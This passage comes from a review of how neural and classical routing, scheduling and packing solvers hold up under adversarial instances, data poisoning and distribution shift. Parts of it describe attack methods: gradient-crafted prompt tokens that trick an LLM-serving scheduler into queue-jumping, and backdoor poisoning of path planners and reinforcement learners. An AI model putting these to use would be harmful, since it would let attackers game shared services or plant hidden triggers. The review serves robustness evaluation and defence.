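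On some attacked instances CBC found no legal solution in time, which is odd because choosing no sets is legal. If such a failure counts as zero weight, six failures among the 20 test instances would be enough to explain a 30% loss. The greedy algorithm cannot fail this way, because it always achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best weight, even on attacked instances.

The abstract of *ROCO* nevertheless reports a loss of over 20% for Gurobi. That figure comes from a harder variant, *maximum coverage with separate coverage constraints*. Elements are black or white, and the solver must cover as much black weight as possible while covering no more than a fixed number of white elements. On the smallest instances, with 30 sets, 150 black elements and 3,000 white ones, the attack reduced Gurobi's average weight from 18.9 to 14.3, a loss of 24%. Gurobi had one second per instance, and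 there were ten test instances. At the two larger sizes, with time limits of two and five seconds, Gurobi lost about 12%.

Gurobi performed poorly under these time limits even without an attack. On the clean instances of both larger sizes, a greedy rule found 4% to 5% more weight than Gurobi did. At the largest size, random edits raised Gurobi's average weight by 7%, so its result after five seconds depends heavily on details of the instance that have nothing to do with an attack. Without a time limit, Gurobi finds the optimum on both clean and attacked instances but takes much longer on the attacked ones. The 24% loss therefore comes from slower solving and matters mainly to users who need an answer within a second.

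### Attacks on running time and on hand-written heuristics

An attacker can also target running time directly. In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) represent an instance as a list of numbers and use a general-purpose optimiser to adjust them so that an exact solver runs as slowly as possible. They don't require the result to stay close to an ordinary instance, and they need no guarantee about the optimum because the solver still returns the right answer.

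Their most striking result is in flow-shop scheduling, where every job visits the machines in the same order. An instance with 10 jobs and 5 machines is just 50 durations between 1 and 100. The commercial solver CP Optimizer took 4.5 seconds to find an optimal solution and prove it optimal for the hardest of 100,000 random instances. It took 238.6 seconds for the instance the search found, and a second exact solver, CP-SAT, had not proved optimality after ten minutes. In the TSP, the search found a 20-city instance that took Concorde 8.0 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for a standard 229-city benchmark.

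Fravel and colleagues also found two ways such results can mislead. First, Concorde makes random choices, so an attack may find an instance that is slow only with the random seeds used in the search. One 20-city instance took 10.0 seconds with those seeds and 1.3 seconds with new ones. Instances found by attacking LKH3 and other randomised solvers also need to be rerun with new seeds. Second, an instance may be hard for only one solver. One flow-shop instance with 6 jobs took CP-SAT 18.2 seconds and CP Optimizer 0.33 seconds.

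If a heuristic can be written as an optimisation problem, a search for bad inputs can use its structure. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (2023) presents MetaOpt, which puts the heuristic and the optimum into one mathematical model and looks for the input that maximises the gap between them. The researchers applied it to packet scheduling, network traffic and vector bin packing, in which items have several sizes, such as memory and processor time. They studied the bad inputs for one traffic heuristic and used them to design a new version whose gap was about ten times smaller.

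### Learned schedulers under disturbance

A learned scheduler might fail in the same way Tetris does, but there appears to be no published attack that raises the makespan of a learned job-shop or flow-shop scheduler. Researchers have instead tested these schedulers against non-adversarial disruptions. *Learning to Optimize Job Shop Scheduling Under Structural Uncertainty* (2026) surveys this work and distinguishes schedulers that assume fixed data from those designed for random durations, new arrivals or machine failures.

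*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), for example, compares a learned scheduler with twelve hand-written rules while machines break down at random. Machines can fail during an operation, just before one or while idle. In one illustration, an operation with 14 time steps of work takes 18 because its machine is down for four. Unlike the edits in *ROCO*, a breakdown can lengthen the best achievable makespan, so a longer makespan doesn't show that any scheduler made a mistake, although this kind of test can still rank the schedulers.

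*Fast Approximations for Job Shop Scheduling* (2021) trains a network on instances that simulate a fault lengthening every task on one machine. CP Optimizer runs for up to half an hour on each instance to produce the training examples. Because the network is trained on these slowdowns, doing well on them is not evidence that it can handle disturbances absent from its training data.

*DL2* (2019) presents a learned scheduler that assigns resources in a cluster of computers that train neural networks. It tested the scheduler with wrong estimates of how long each job would train, and the average completion time rose only slightly as the errors grew. This is encouraging, but the errors were not chosen to do damage, and in *ROCO* random deletions did much less harm than chosen ones.

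Deliberately hard scheduling instances are older than neural solvers. *Learning to schedule job-shop problems* (2021) recounts how the ORB benchmark began in Bonn in 1986. Guests were challenged to invent difficult processing orders. For each order, the organisers drew two random sets of durations and kept the set with the larger gap between the optimum and a standard lower bound. The guests could not have been targeting a neural solver, so these instances test general difficulty rather than the weaknesses of a particular solver.

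The guarantee that the optimum gets no worse would easily carry over to learned job-shop schedulers. Shortening an operation keeps every existing order of work feasible and delays none of them, so the best makespan cannot rise. If a trained scheduler then produced a longer schedule, the increase would be due to the scheduler.

### Users who misreport their jobs

Some attackers care only about their own job and may succeed without changing the quality of the whole schedule. The best evidence concerns Decima, a learned scheduler for computing clusters. In *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018), Decima reduced the average completion time of ten database queries by 45% compared with first-come, first-served scheduling. Each job consists of stages, some of which must wait for others. A neural network scores every stage that is ready to run, using features such as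 estimated duration and number of tasks, and Decima schedules the highest-scoring stage next.

Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, asked whether a user can get a job started earlier by exaggerating its total duration and number of tasks. A scheduler is *strategy-proof* if such a lie never gets the job started earlier. First come, first served is strategy-proof because it ignores both figures. In the study, the user could inflate the figures to up to 20 times their true values, as long as the average task did not appear shorter than it was.

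Wu and colleagues gave each input a range covering every permitted lie and calculated the range of possible scores, because testing many individual lies would not prove that none of them works. If the user's job can never score higher than every other job, the scheduler is safe in that situation. If the ranges are too loose to decide, the method narrows them and, as a last step, uses Gurobi.

Wu and colleagues checked 298 situations with five or ten jobs. They report that Decima was provably safe in 257, a lie worked in 20, and 28 remained undecided. These counts add up to 305, so at least one figure is wrong, but a lie appears to have worked in roughly 7% of cases. In a longer test, the user wanted a job to start within the next five decisions and could inflate the figures up to tenfold. A lie worked in 8 of 30 situations, and they proved the other 22 safe.

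Neither percentage estimates how often lying helps in practice, because the study selected situations where the decision was already close. It doesn't measure how much sooner the job finished or how long other users waited. It also leaves out the most obvious lie, which is to understate a job's length. Users would be more tempted to do this than to exaggerate, because a scheduler that aims for a low average completion time would tend to favour short jobs.

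Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026), in *Jumping the Line*, studied that second temptation in servers that run large language models. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so a scheduler called TRAIL uses a small network to predict it from the user's prompt, and serves the requests with the shortest predicted answers first. The attacker adds 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) to the prompt, chosen with the network's gradients to lower the predicted length.

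The added text lowered the predicted length by up to 83%, but the actual answers shrank much less. In tests with 20 ordinary requests and five manipulated ones, the manipulated requests finished up to 1.53 times faster on average, saving about a third of the time. Some answers got worse, so the attacker may have to accept lower quality in exchange for speed. The attack is white-box because the attacker needs the model and the predictor to construct the text. Sorting the predictions into a few broad classes reduced the advantage because a slightly lower prediction no longer moves a request ahead.

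The network in TRAIL only predicts the length of each request. Once the lengths are known, serving the shortest request first is easy and, under standard assumptions, gives the lowest average completion time. The attack therefore succeeds without involving a hard combinatorial problem, and it would also threaten a classical scheduler that relied on the same predictions. There appears to be no comparable study of customers who misstate their orders in routing or packing.

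### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can tamper with the training data could plant a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes the network produce bad solutions whenever an instance contains a certain pattern. No one appears to have published such an attack on a routing, scheduling or packing solver.

The closest work, *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations* (2024), attacks networks that plan a path across a map. The attacker computes paths that show the unwanted behaviour and adds them to the training data, together with maps that contain the trigger. Poisoning 5% of the data was enough for a high success rate. A supervised routing solver that learns from a downloaded file of optimal tours could be vulnerable to a similar attack, although a buyer could recompute a sample of the tours with Concorde and compare their lengths.

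Solvers trained by reinforcement learning have no such file to poison. *SleeperNets* (2024) shows that reinforcement learning in general is vulnerable to an attack that alters rewards during training and succeeds while tampering with less than 0.05% of the data. But the attacker must interfere with training. For a solver like the Attention Model, which trains on random cities and computes tour lengths itself, this would mean breaking into the developer's program. Outsiders can interfere more easily when a company trains on its past orders, since any customer can place orders that later become training instances, but customers still cannot change the rewards.

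## Attacks that reorder the items in online packing

In online packing, an attacker can harm a solver's performance by changing only the order in which items arrive. In the three-dimensional version, boxes travel along a conveyor to a robot arm, which can reach only the front box and must place it before taking the next. Sensors may show a few of the boxes behind it. Each box must rest stably in the bin. Packing ends when the front box doesn't fit anywhere, and the score is the bin's utilisation at that point.

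A small example shows how order matters. Suppose a bin measures 2 × 2 × 2, boxes must stay upright, and the conveyor carries four unit cubes and a flat 2 × 2 × 1 board. If the board comes first, it covers the floor and the cubes fit on top, filling the bin. If a cube comes first and the board second, the board would have to balance on the cube, so packing ends with one-eighth of the bin filled, whatever the packer does.

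The other example comes from Pan, Chen and Lin's *Adjustable Robust Reinforcement Learning for Online 3D Bin Packing*. The same bin now has to hold a 1 × 2 × 2 slab, which fills half of it, a 1 × 1 × 2 column and two unit cubes. If the slab comes first, the packer can stack the two cubes beside it and stand the column in the remaining corner. Now suppose the order is cube, column, slab, cube, and the packer puts the first cube in one corner and the column in the diagonally opposite corner. Both halves of the floor are then partly occupied, so the slab does not fit and the bin closes three-eighths full. If the packer had stood the column next to the cube, the slab would have fitted in the other half and the last cube on top of the first.

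Utilisation collapses in both examples, but only in the second did the packer make a mistake.

### How the attacker works

At every turn, the attacker sees the bin and the next few boxes, and moves one of those boxes to the front. The packer places it, and a new box joins the end of the queue. With 20 visible boxes there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, but the attacker only has to choose among 20 options because the order of the remaining boxes doesn't matter until the next turn.

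Pan and colleagues trained a separate neural network to attack each packer, using reinforcement learning to minimise utilisation. The attack is black-box, so it also works on hand-written packing rules.

Attacks on reinforcement-learning systems more often add numerical noise to what the system observes or does. Pan and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for online packing, because noise in a box's measurements may not match anything that happens on a real conveyor, and noise in the record of the bin could break physical constraints. The order of the boxes, however, already varies by chance.

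The arrival order also varies for more systematic reasons. *Effective Online 3D Bin Packing with Lookahead Parcels* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes sorting centres that have little space and must unload trucks as they arrive. A truck from a clothing warehouse brings parcels of similar sizes and one from a food warehouse brings a mixture, so the conveyor carries long runs of parcels unlike the pooled data used to train learned packers. These runs make an unlucky order more plausible than it would be if parcels were drawn independently at random. But truck drivers do not choose each parcel according to what would fit worst in the bin, so the attack is still a much worse case than ordinary unloading.

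### Results for neural packers and hand-written rules

The main test used a 10 × 10 × 10 bin and 3,000 sequences of boxes, whose sides were whole numbers from 1 to 5, all equally likely. Every packer saw only the first box, while the attacker saw 5, 10, 15 or 20.

Two of the packers, PCT and CDRL, were neural. PCT lists feasible positions for the current box, and its network chooses among them. CDRL works on a bin divided into a grid. The other six packers were hand-written rules. For example, deep-bottom-left takes the lowest and leftmost position available, and heightmap-minimisation takes the position that adds least to the occupied volume, counting any gaps the box covers as occupied. The table gives average utilisation in per cent.

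| Packer | No attack | 5 visible | 10 visible | 15 visible | 20 visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCT (neural) | 76.6 | 63.6 | 58.7 | 50.9 | 40.5 |
| CDRL (neural) | 74.1 | 61.5 | 56.1 | 54.6 | 51.0 |
| OnlineBPH | 64.1 | 47.1 | 44.0 | 29.8 | 22.4 |
| Deep-bottom-left | 63.6 | 40.4 | 28.5 | 26.0 | 21.3 |
| Best-match-first | 62.0 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 33.7 |
| Least surface area | 60.9 | 46.0 | 42.2 | 38.6 | 35.6 |
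| Heightmap-minimisation | 56.1 | 49.1 | 46.5 | 43.4 | 40.4 |
| Largest accessible space | 53.0 | 43.0 | 40.8 | 39.0 | 38.3 |

PCT loses almost half of its utilisation when the attacker sees 20 boxes. The attack removes the whole 20-percentage-point lead that training had given PCT over the heightmap-minimisation rule. The standard deviation of PCT's utilisation also rises from 6.0 to 15.3 points, so some bins close far emptier than the average. CDRL's standard deviation hardly changes.

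The same table can also be used to defend neural packers. With five visible boxes, both neural packers lose about 13 points, while four of the six rules lose more, and both stay more than 12 points above the best rule. Even with 20 visible boxes, CDRL fills more of the bin than any rule does, and two popular rules lose over 40 points each. The rules that lose least, heightmap-minimisation and largest accessible space, were the worst before the attack. Shortest Job First looked stable in *ROCO* for a similar reason.

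Pan and colleagues also tested boxes whose length and width could take any value between 0.1 and 0.5 of the bin's side. PCT fell from 65.6% to 30.4% with 20 visible boxes, but it beat all four rules in that test at every attack strength. Under the strongest attack, the best rule, least surface area, reached 27.1%.

A company choosing between these packers would therefore have little reason to prefer a rule for robustness. It would have some reason to prefer CDRL to PCT, since the two differ by only 2.5 points without an attack but by 10.5 under the strongest one.

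These rankings depend on how well each attacker learned its task. A poorly trained attacker would make its packer look more robust than it is, so the figures are upper bounds on worst-case utilisation. OnlineBPH's sudden drop from 44.0% to 29.8% between 10 and 15 visible boxes may be partly due to a better-trained attacker as well as a larger choice of boxes.

### How much of the drop is the packer's fault

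This experiment doesn't need a separate control with random moves of the same size, which the gradient attacks on routing lacked. The boxes are drawn independently at random, so moving a randomly chosen visible box to the front would leave the statistics of the sequence unchanged. The results without an attack therefore serve as the control, and the whole drop comes from the attacker's choices.

The drop may not come entirely from the packer's weaknesses. Pan and colleagues do not compute the best utilisation that any packer could achieve against the attacker, and the attacker can close a bin early even if the packer makes no mistakes. For example, if a packer builds perfectly level layers, a box five units tall no longer fits once the surface rises past half the bin's height. If boxes must stay upright, one in five is that tall, so the next random box has a 20% chance of ending the packing.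 An attacker that can choose from five random boxes has a 67% chance of having a tall one to send, and one that can choose from 20 has a 99% chance. This packer's bins would close barely half full under the strongest attack, although its layers have no gaps. A cleverer packer could keep part of the floor clear for tall boxes, but this would have other drawbacks.

The attacker also changes which boxes the packer receives, because the visible boxes it passed over are still on the conveyor when a bin closes. PCT packs about 27 boxes and leaves five when five are visible, but packs about 22 and leaves 20 when 20 are visible. In the second case, the attacker has in effect selected half of the boxes as well as reordering them. Pan and colleagues found that the attacker favours small boxes, especially early on, and does so more strongly when more boxes are visible. Small boxes at the bottom make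 it harder to build a flat surface that will support later ones. But sending the boxes in order of size would be a poor attack. In the example with the slab, that order puts the two cubes first, and the packer can still fill the bin.

The numbers of packed boxes show how large this effect is. Dividing the average volume packed by the average number of boxes gives a typical box volume of 25.5 units for PCT without an attack and 18.6 under attack with 20 visible boxes. CDRL packs slightly more boxes under the strongest attack (29.9) than without one (29.1), so its entire loss of utilisation corresponds to smaller boxes. Pan and colleagues limited the number of visible boxes because they recognised this problem. The results with five visible boxes are the closest to a pure test of order, and there PCT's utilisation drops by 13 points rather than 36.

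Calculating the best packing of each attacked sequence in hindsight would be of limited help. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study a firm that serves customers from limited stock while an adversary sees what is left and picks the next type of customer. A plan made in hindsight may serve customers who would never have come if the firm had followed that plan. They prove that the gap between such a plan and every online policy can be arbitrarily large. The same problem arises in packing, because a better packer would have left the bin in a different state and the attacker would have sent different boxes.

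They instead ask what revenue the best possible policy could *guarantee* against an adversary that responds to it, which they can compute exactly for small instances. Two established hand-designed rules, each tested on a different problem, secured 93.5% and 75.0% of that value, while policies trained against the adversary secured 99.9%. The adversary beat the rules by first sending customers who led them to use up resources that later customers needed more. A similar calculation for a very small bin would show how much of the loss in packing is unavoidable.

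An easier check is to run several packers on the same inputs. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, recommend such paired comparisons because a bad result may reflect a hard workload rather than a poor algorithm. For packing, an experimenter could record the sequences the attacker built against PCT and run the other packers on them. Sequences that every packer handles badly are probably hard, while those that only PCT handles badly expose a weakness in PCT. The published test ran each packer only against its own attacker.

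There is still good evidence that PCT's own weaknesses cause part of the loss. When the packer can see all 20 boxes that the attacker sees, ordinary PCT keeps 41.9% utilisation under attack, while copies retrained on attacked sequences keep up to 58.7% against their own attackers. Unless those attackers were much weaker, about 17 points of PCT's loss were avoidable.

Seeing ahead does not by itself protect PCT. Its 41.9% is hardly better than the 40.5% it achieves when it sees one box, and it does slightly worse than that with 10 or 15 visible boxes. A plausible explanation is that PCT learned to treat the second box in the queue as the next to arrive, which the attacker can make false at every turn. Fang and colleagues also found that, even without an attacker, giving PCT the upcoming parcels as input was not enough. They got better results with a tree search that tries out placements for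 those parcels and relies less on the learned policy when the parcels are rare in the training data.

### Other attacks on learned packing

Researchers disagree about whether reordering is a modest change. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep-Learning Algorithm-Selection Models by Evolving Adversarial Instances*, Hart and colleagues decided against reordering items because a new order can produce a very different instance. Instead, they changed each item's size by at most one unit, in one-dimensional problems with items of size 20 to 100 and bins of size 150. The network they attacked chooses between best-fit and first-fit, which uses the first bin with room.

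Hart and colleagues tried 500 random sets of changes on each instance that the network had originally classified correctly. For more than half of the instances with 120 items and 97% of those with 250, at least one set caused a misclassification. An evolutionary search then succeeded on about a third of the remaining shorter instances and 57% of the remaining longer ones. Often the small change had reversed which rule was better, but the network's choice stayed the same. Such a mistake may have little effect if the two rules pack almost equally well, and Hart and colleagues count wrong choices rather than extra bins.

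*The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) explains that best-fit never needs more than 1.7 times the optimal number of bins in the one-dimensional problem, whatever order the items arrive in. PCT and CDRL have no comparable guarantee in three dimensions. When an adversary chooses the item sizes but the items arrive in random order, the strongest lower bound known for best-fit before the 2026 paper was 1.3 times the optimum.

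*RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) attacks packing rules that a language model has written as code. It searches for the mix of item sizes, within a set distance of the training mix, on which a rule performs worst. It measures waste against a lower bound on the number of bins, which partly accounts for mixes that are harder for any rule to pack. It uses the attack mainly to generate harder instances for the language model's next attempts at writing a rule.

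Karimi and colleagues tested written rules on an online knapsack problem, in which requests for space on a graphics processor arrive one at a time and the rule must accept or reject each. Rules designed for high average value beat first come, first served by about 30% on average, but did worse on 7.5% of real request streams. Most of these failures occurred on short streams, which ended after the rules had rejected low-value requests to save room for better ones but before those arrived. Adding difficult streams to the design process did not remove the failures, and rules from *RAISE* still did worse than first come, first served on 7.4% of streams.

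Researchers tested learned online algorithms on worst-case inputs before the attack on PCT. *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes earlier work that trained online knapsack policies on distributions experts already knew to be hard, and replaces those distributions with an adversary that learns from scratch.

In offline packing, the solver receives all the items at once and can pack them in any order, so a reordering attack has no purpose. The nearest equivalent is the gradient attack on knapsack problems with two objectives. There appears to be no published attack on a neural solver for offline three-dimensional packing.

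In robotic packing, a stack can also collapse, a risk that utilisation alone does not capture. *RoboBPP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulates gravity, friction and a robot arm, and tests packers including PCT, CDRL and deep-bottom-left on orders from three industries, but without an attacker. Nobody appears to have trained a reordering attacker in such a simulator, where it could learn to topple the stack rather than just leave gaps in it.

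## Tests on instances unlike the training data

Most companies will meet instances that have changed for ordinary reasons, such as new customers or larger orders, rather than the worst instances an attacker could find. Pei, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Rehearsing and Refining*, found such drift in six months of delivery records from five cities. They compared customer maps from pairs of days by measuring how closely the distances between customers on one day could match those on the other. Apart from small fluctuations, the maps differed more the further apart the days were, and the number of customers also drifted, so a solver trained only once would slowly go out of date.

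Researchers test how a solver handles distribution shift by training it on one kind of instance and measuring its average gap on another. This average is closer to what a user would experience than an attacker's worst case. Real instances usually differ from the training data in several ways at once, so researchers also generate artificial ones that differ in only one or two.

### Customer layout

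*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) compares four constructive solvers on seven layouts. The Attention Model and POMO do most of their computing once, before they start building the tour. LEHD does most of it during construction, using six layers at every step to compare the current city, the starting city and all the unvisited ones. L2C-Insert can place the next city anywhere in the partial tour instead of only at the end. All four were trained on uniform maps of 100 cities. The table gives their average gaps on uniform and clustered maps of three sizes.

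| Solver | 100, uniform | 100, clustered | 500, uniform | 500, clustered | 1,000, uniform | 1,000, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Model | 4.35% | 41.40% | 20.95% | 51.78% | 34.82% | 75.53% |
| POMO | 0.85% | 7.00% | 34.01% | 43.54% | 51.84% | 66.42% |
| L2C-Insert | 0.46% | 1.06% | 2.19% | 5.58% | 4.51% | 9.45% |
| LEHD | 0.57% | 1.49% | 1.62% | 5.41% | 3.21% | 9.58% |

At 100 cities, only the layout differs from the training data, and this change alone makes the Attention Model's tours 41% too long. The newer solvers' gaps also more than double but stay below 1.5%. Every solver built a single tour greedily, which makes the designs easier to compare but means that POMO ran without its usual multiple starts.

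On a layout called expansion, LEHD did worse than POMO. Its gap at 100 cities was 5.16%, compared with 4.59% for POMO, and half of LEHD's tours visited the cities on the map's outer boundary in the wrong order.

Tests on a much larger set of layouts confirm that LEHD's advantage at this size is uneven. *MixRoute* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 179 shifted settings: 54 for the TSP, 64 for the CVRP and 61 for the CVRP with time windows. Every instance has 100 customers. The TSP settings cover nine families of layout, including rings, stripes, clusters and beta-distributed coordinates, which can crowd cities towards the edges or into a corner.

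| Solver | Uniform | Clustered | Beta | Stripes | Average of all ten layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 0.88% | 3.89% | 1.86% | 2.99% | 1.70% |
| LEHD | 0.57% | 1.62% | 5.71% | 5.03% | 1.71% |
| MixRoute | 0.54% | 2.12% | 0.69% | 1.14% | 0.87% |

LEHD and POMO perform equally well on average, but LEHD does better on clustered maps and much worse on beta and striped ones. On the benchmark's expansion maps, LEHD's gap was only 0.64%, an eighth of the gap Askari and colleagues measured on maps of the same name. These layouts have adjustable parameters, so passing a test on "expansion" or "clustered" maps shows only that a solver works at the settings tested.

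MixRoute is Yi and colleagues' own solver. It has POMO's design and trains only on uniform maps, but changes *normalisation*, the step that rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard average and spread. POMO calculates these over all the cities in an instance. MixRoute also calculates them over a batch of instances and within each city's own embedding, and it learns how to weight the three versions. It even beat AMDKD-POMO, a version of POMO that learned from several layouts and averaged 1.05%. This result suggests that the network is part of the reason solvers struggle with new layouts, although many researchers have assumed that solvers need varied training data to cope with them.

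### Number of customers

Adding cities to a square also brings them closer together. The average distance from a random city to its nearest neighbour is about 0.05 with 100 cities and 0.016 with 1,000, so testing a solver on more cities than it was trained on also tests it on unfamiliar distances.

POMO performs very badly on maps much larger than those it was trained on. On uniform maps, its gap rises from 0.85% at 100 cities, the training size, to 52% at 1,000, while LEHD's rises from 0.57% to 3.2%. LEHD's gap is about 94% smaller than POMO's on large uniform maps and 86% smaller on large clustered ones. POMO was better than the Attention Model at 100 cities but is worse at 500 and 1,000 on uniform maps, so a ranking at the training size may not hold at other sizes. POMO also does worse on smaller maps, with a gap of 5.3% on uniform maps of 20 cities.

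Performance worsens even more in capacitated routing. With 100 uniformly distributed customers, POMO had the smallest gap of the four solvers, 2.98% compared with 4.18% for LEHD. With 1,000, its gap was 302%, so its routes were about four times as long as those of the classical solver HGS. The Attention Model's gap was 64% and LEHD's was 4.0%.

The tests so far all use artificial maps. Ba and colleagues tested solvers trained on uniform random instances on public benchmarks with up to 100,000 cities, including maps of countries and layouts of computer chips. They used greedy decoding and the best-performing published version of each solver. The table gives average gaps for the TSP.

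| Solver | Under 1,000 cities | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEHD | 4.85% | 20.13% | 49.35% |
| L2C-Insert | 4.39% | 18.12% | 30.94% |
| L2R | 5.89% | 9.22% | 8.52% |
| Random insertion | 10.60% | 15.32% | 16.37% |
| Nearest neighbour | 25.29% | 26.66% | 25.01% |
| LKH3 | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.08% |

Above 1,000 cities, LEHD does worse than random insertion, a simple rule that takes the cities in random order and puts each where it lengthens the tour least. On uniform maps with 1,000 cities, LEHD's gap was 3.1%. The averages in the table overstate LEHD's performance because they leave out the maps it failed to solve, where it ran out of memory or time or returned a tour more than twice the best known length. It solved only 11 of the 50 largest maps.

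L2R, which considers only a reduced set of candidate cities at each step, solved every instance and beat both simple rules at every size. It took about two and a half minutes on average for the largest maps, whereas LKH3 took about four hours. LKH3 is far more accurate, but L2R is an option for users who need an answer in minutes.

Repeated search can recover most of the loss. DRHG, which destroys and rebuilds parts of a tour 1,000 times with the help of a network, had gaps of 0.10%, 1.46% and 4.46% on the three groups of TSP maps. But on the CVRP, its gap was 11% even on instances with fewer than 1,000 customers.

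Classical solvers also do worse on larger instances when their time is limited. Ba and colleagues gave HGS a third of a second per customer, and its average CVRP gap rose from 0.29% on the smallest group to 7.86% on the largest. The gap for AILS-II, a newer classical heuristic, reached only 1.58%. HGS has no training data, so the more likely cause of its larger gap is a time limit that grows only in proportion to the number of customers.

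### Demand, capacity and time windows

Two CVRP instances with the same locations can differ greatly if their vehicle capacities differ. With an average demand of 5, a vehicle with the usual capacity of 50 can serve about ten customers per trip. With a capacity of 20, it can serve about four, so 100 customers need at least 25 trips. With a capacity of 250, two trips may be enough, and the problem resembles two TSPs. Capacity also affects the solver's inputs, because solvers usually receive each demand as a fraction of the capacity. The average demand input is 0.25 at a capacity of 20 and 0.02 at 250.

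Yi and colleagues varied capacity and demand separately. For demand, they kept the range the same and changed the shape of the distribution, for example by making most orders small or by having many small and many large ones.

| Solver | Ordinary instances | Changed demands | Changed capacities |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | −0.93% | 1.49% | 8.34% |
| LEHD | 2.77% | 2.88% | 3.97% |
| MixRoute | −1.03% | 1.24% | 3.36% |
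| LEHD-VCT+MEM | 0.69% | 2.59% | 1.68% |

These gaps are relative to a short run of LKH3, so a negative gap means only that the solver beat that run. Changing the capacities worsened POMO's performance more than changing the demands did, and more than most changes of layout. LEHD-VCT+MEM, a version of LEHD trained on varied capacities and time windows, performed best when capacities changed. For this shift, suitable training data helped more than MixRoute's new normalisation did.

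Time windows require a vehicle to reach each customer within a given period. Yi and colleagues changed the windows' widths, their times of day, and whether nearby customers had similar windows. On ordinary instances, POMO's gap relative to HGS was 3.57% and MixRoute's was 3.19%. When the widths changed, POMO's gap rose to 7.73% and MixRoute's to 12.55%, so the normalisation that helped with new maps made results worse here.

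HGS, the reference solver, probably did badly on some of these instances in the ten seconds it had for each. LEHD-VCT+MEM had a gap to HGS of 19% on ordinary instances with time windows but −4.7% when the timing changed, which means it beat HGS. A solver that is usually so far behind is unlikely to have become excellent on unfamiliar timings.

### Where neural solvers came out ahead

A neural solver might beat a classical one if its training data closely enough resemble the instances it has to solve. Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025), in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, tested this in a setting that resembles a delivery company with regular customers. They fixed a base map, usually of 10,000 customers, and drew 100 of them at random for each training and test instance. They compared four neural solvers with HGS under limits of 0.7,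 5 and 50 seconds per instance, and added a simple search to the constructive solvers so that these could use the time allowed.

HGS beat all four neural solvers at every time limit on six of the seven CVRP test sets. Neural solvers won on the other set, whose base map had 10,000 customers, half of them in clusters, and whose orders were all the same size. On that set, POMO's routes were 2.6% shorter than those of HGS at 0.7 seconds and 3.9% shorter at 50 seconds. SGBS, which adds a guided search and further training to POMO, found routes 4.2% shorter than those of HGS at 50 seconds.

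Having the same customers in training and testing does not seem to explain the win. Thyssens and colleagues also used a base map of the same type with only 200 customers, so each instance contained half of them. If repeated customers helped, POMO should have done especially well there, but it was 1.3% to 1.4% behind HGS. They also retrained three of the solvers in the ordinary way, on fresh maps of the same type. Training on the base map gave the smaller gap in 13 of 24 comparisons, about what chance would produce.

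The size of POMO's win is also surprising, because LKH3 and HGS work differently, yet their results on that set were within 0.6% of each other. If POMO's routes were in fact 4% shorter, both classical solvers must have missed the optimum by about the same amount on instances with only 100 customers, even with 50 seconds per instance. An independent check of the lengths and loads of POMO's routes would show whether they did. The study ran each solver once on 128 instances per set.

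Soroka, Meshcheryakov and Gerasimov (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning solution for pickup and delivery routing problems*, tested a modified version of the neural solver JAMPR on pickup and delivery with capacity limits and time windows. They trained it on uniformly spread customers, then replaced a growing share of these with customers clustered around the centre of the map. With up to about 25% replaced, the neural solver's quick first solution was still better than what OR-Tools, Google's classical toolkit, had found in the same time. As the share grew further, the neural solver's results got worse while those of OR-Tools stayed about the same.

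JAMPR's advantage over OR-Tools depends on the time available. On unshifted instances with 100 or 200 points, OR-Tools had caught up after about 70 seconds, and on large instances it finished about 20% ahead. OR-Tools found no solution for some instances, even in 200 seconds, while JAMPR always returned one. But Soroka and colleagues let JAMPR leave customers out for a penalty, which makes returning a solution much easier. The result supports using a neural solver when an answer is needed within seconds and the orders have changed only moderately.

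### Item sizes and bin sizes in packing

A change in item sizes can require a different packing strategy. *Beyond Average Performance* (2026), a study of automatic algorithm design, uses bins of size 100 and three distributions of item sizes. The first is uniform from 1 to 100. The second is a Weibull distribution, which makes small and medium items common. In the third, every item is either between 10 and 20 or between 80 and 90. Here, a good packer has to match each large item with a small one that fits. For example, an item of 82 leaves room for one of 18 but not for one of 19. Developing a rule on small and medium items does little to encourage such matching.

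Packing rules written by language models can easily become specialised to the instances used to design them. In the usual method, a language model proposes rules as code, a program scores them on training instances, and the model revises the best ones. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared such rules with hand-designed ones on a large collection of bin-packing benchmarks. The new rules clearly outperformed the hand-designed ones on the class of instances used to design them, but all except one, labelled FS1, failed to generalise to other distributions. Two of them, EoH and FSW, ranked eighth and tenth on the benchmark collection.

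These rules are short programs, so their failure cannot come from anything peculiar to neural networks. Selecting a rule by its score on a narrow set of instances is enough to produce the same weakness. Hand-designed rules such as best-fit may avoid it partly because their designers reasoned about all possible items instead of tuning the rules to a sample.

*Deliberate Planning of 3D Bin Packing on Packing Configuration Trees* (2025), a paper by developers of neural packers, describes a newer version of PCT, the packer that lost almost half its utilisation to a reordering attack. It reports that this version generalises well to item sizes from other distributions, including normal distributions with larger or smaller average items. This is compatible with the attack result, because a packer may handle a change in average size quite well and still be vulnerable to an opponent that picks each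 item based on what is already in the bin.

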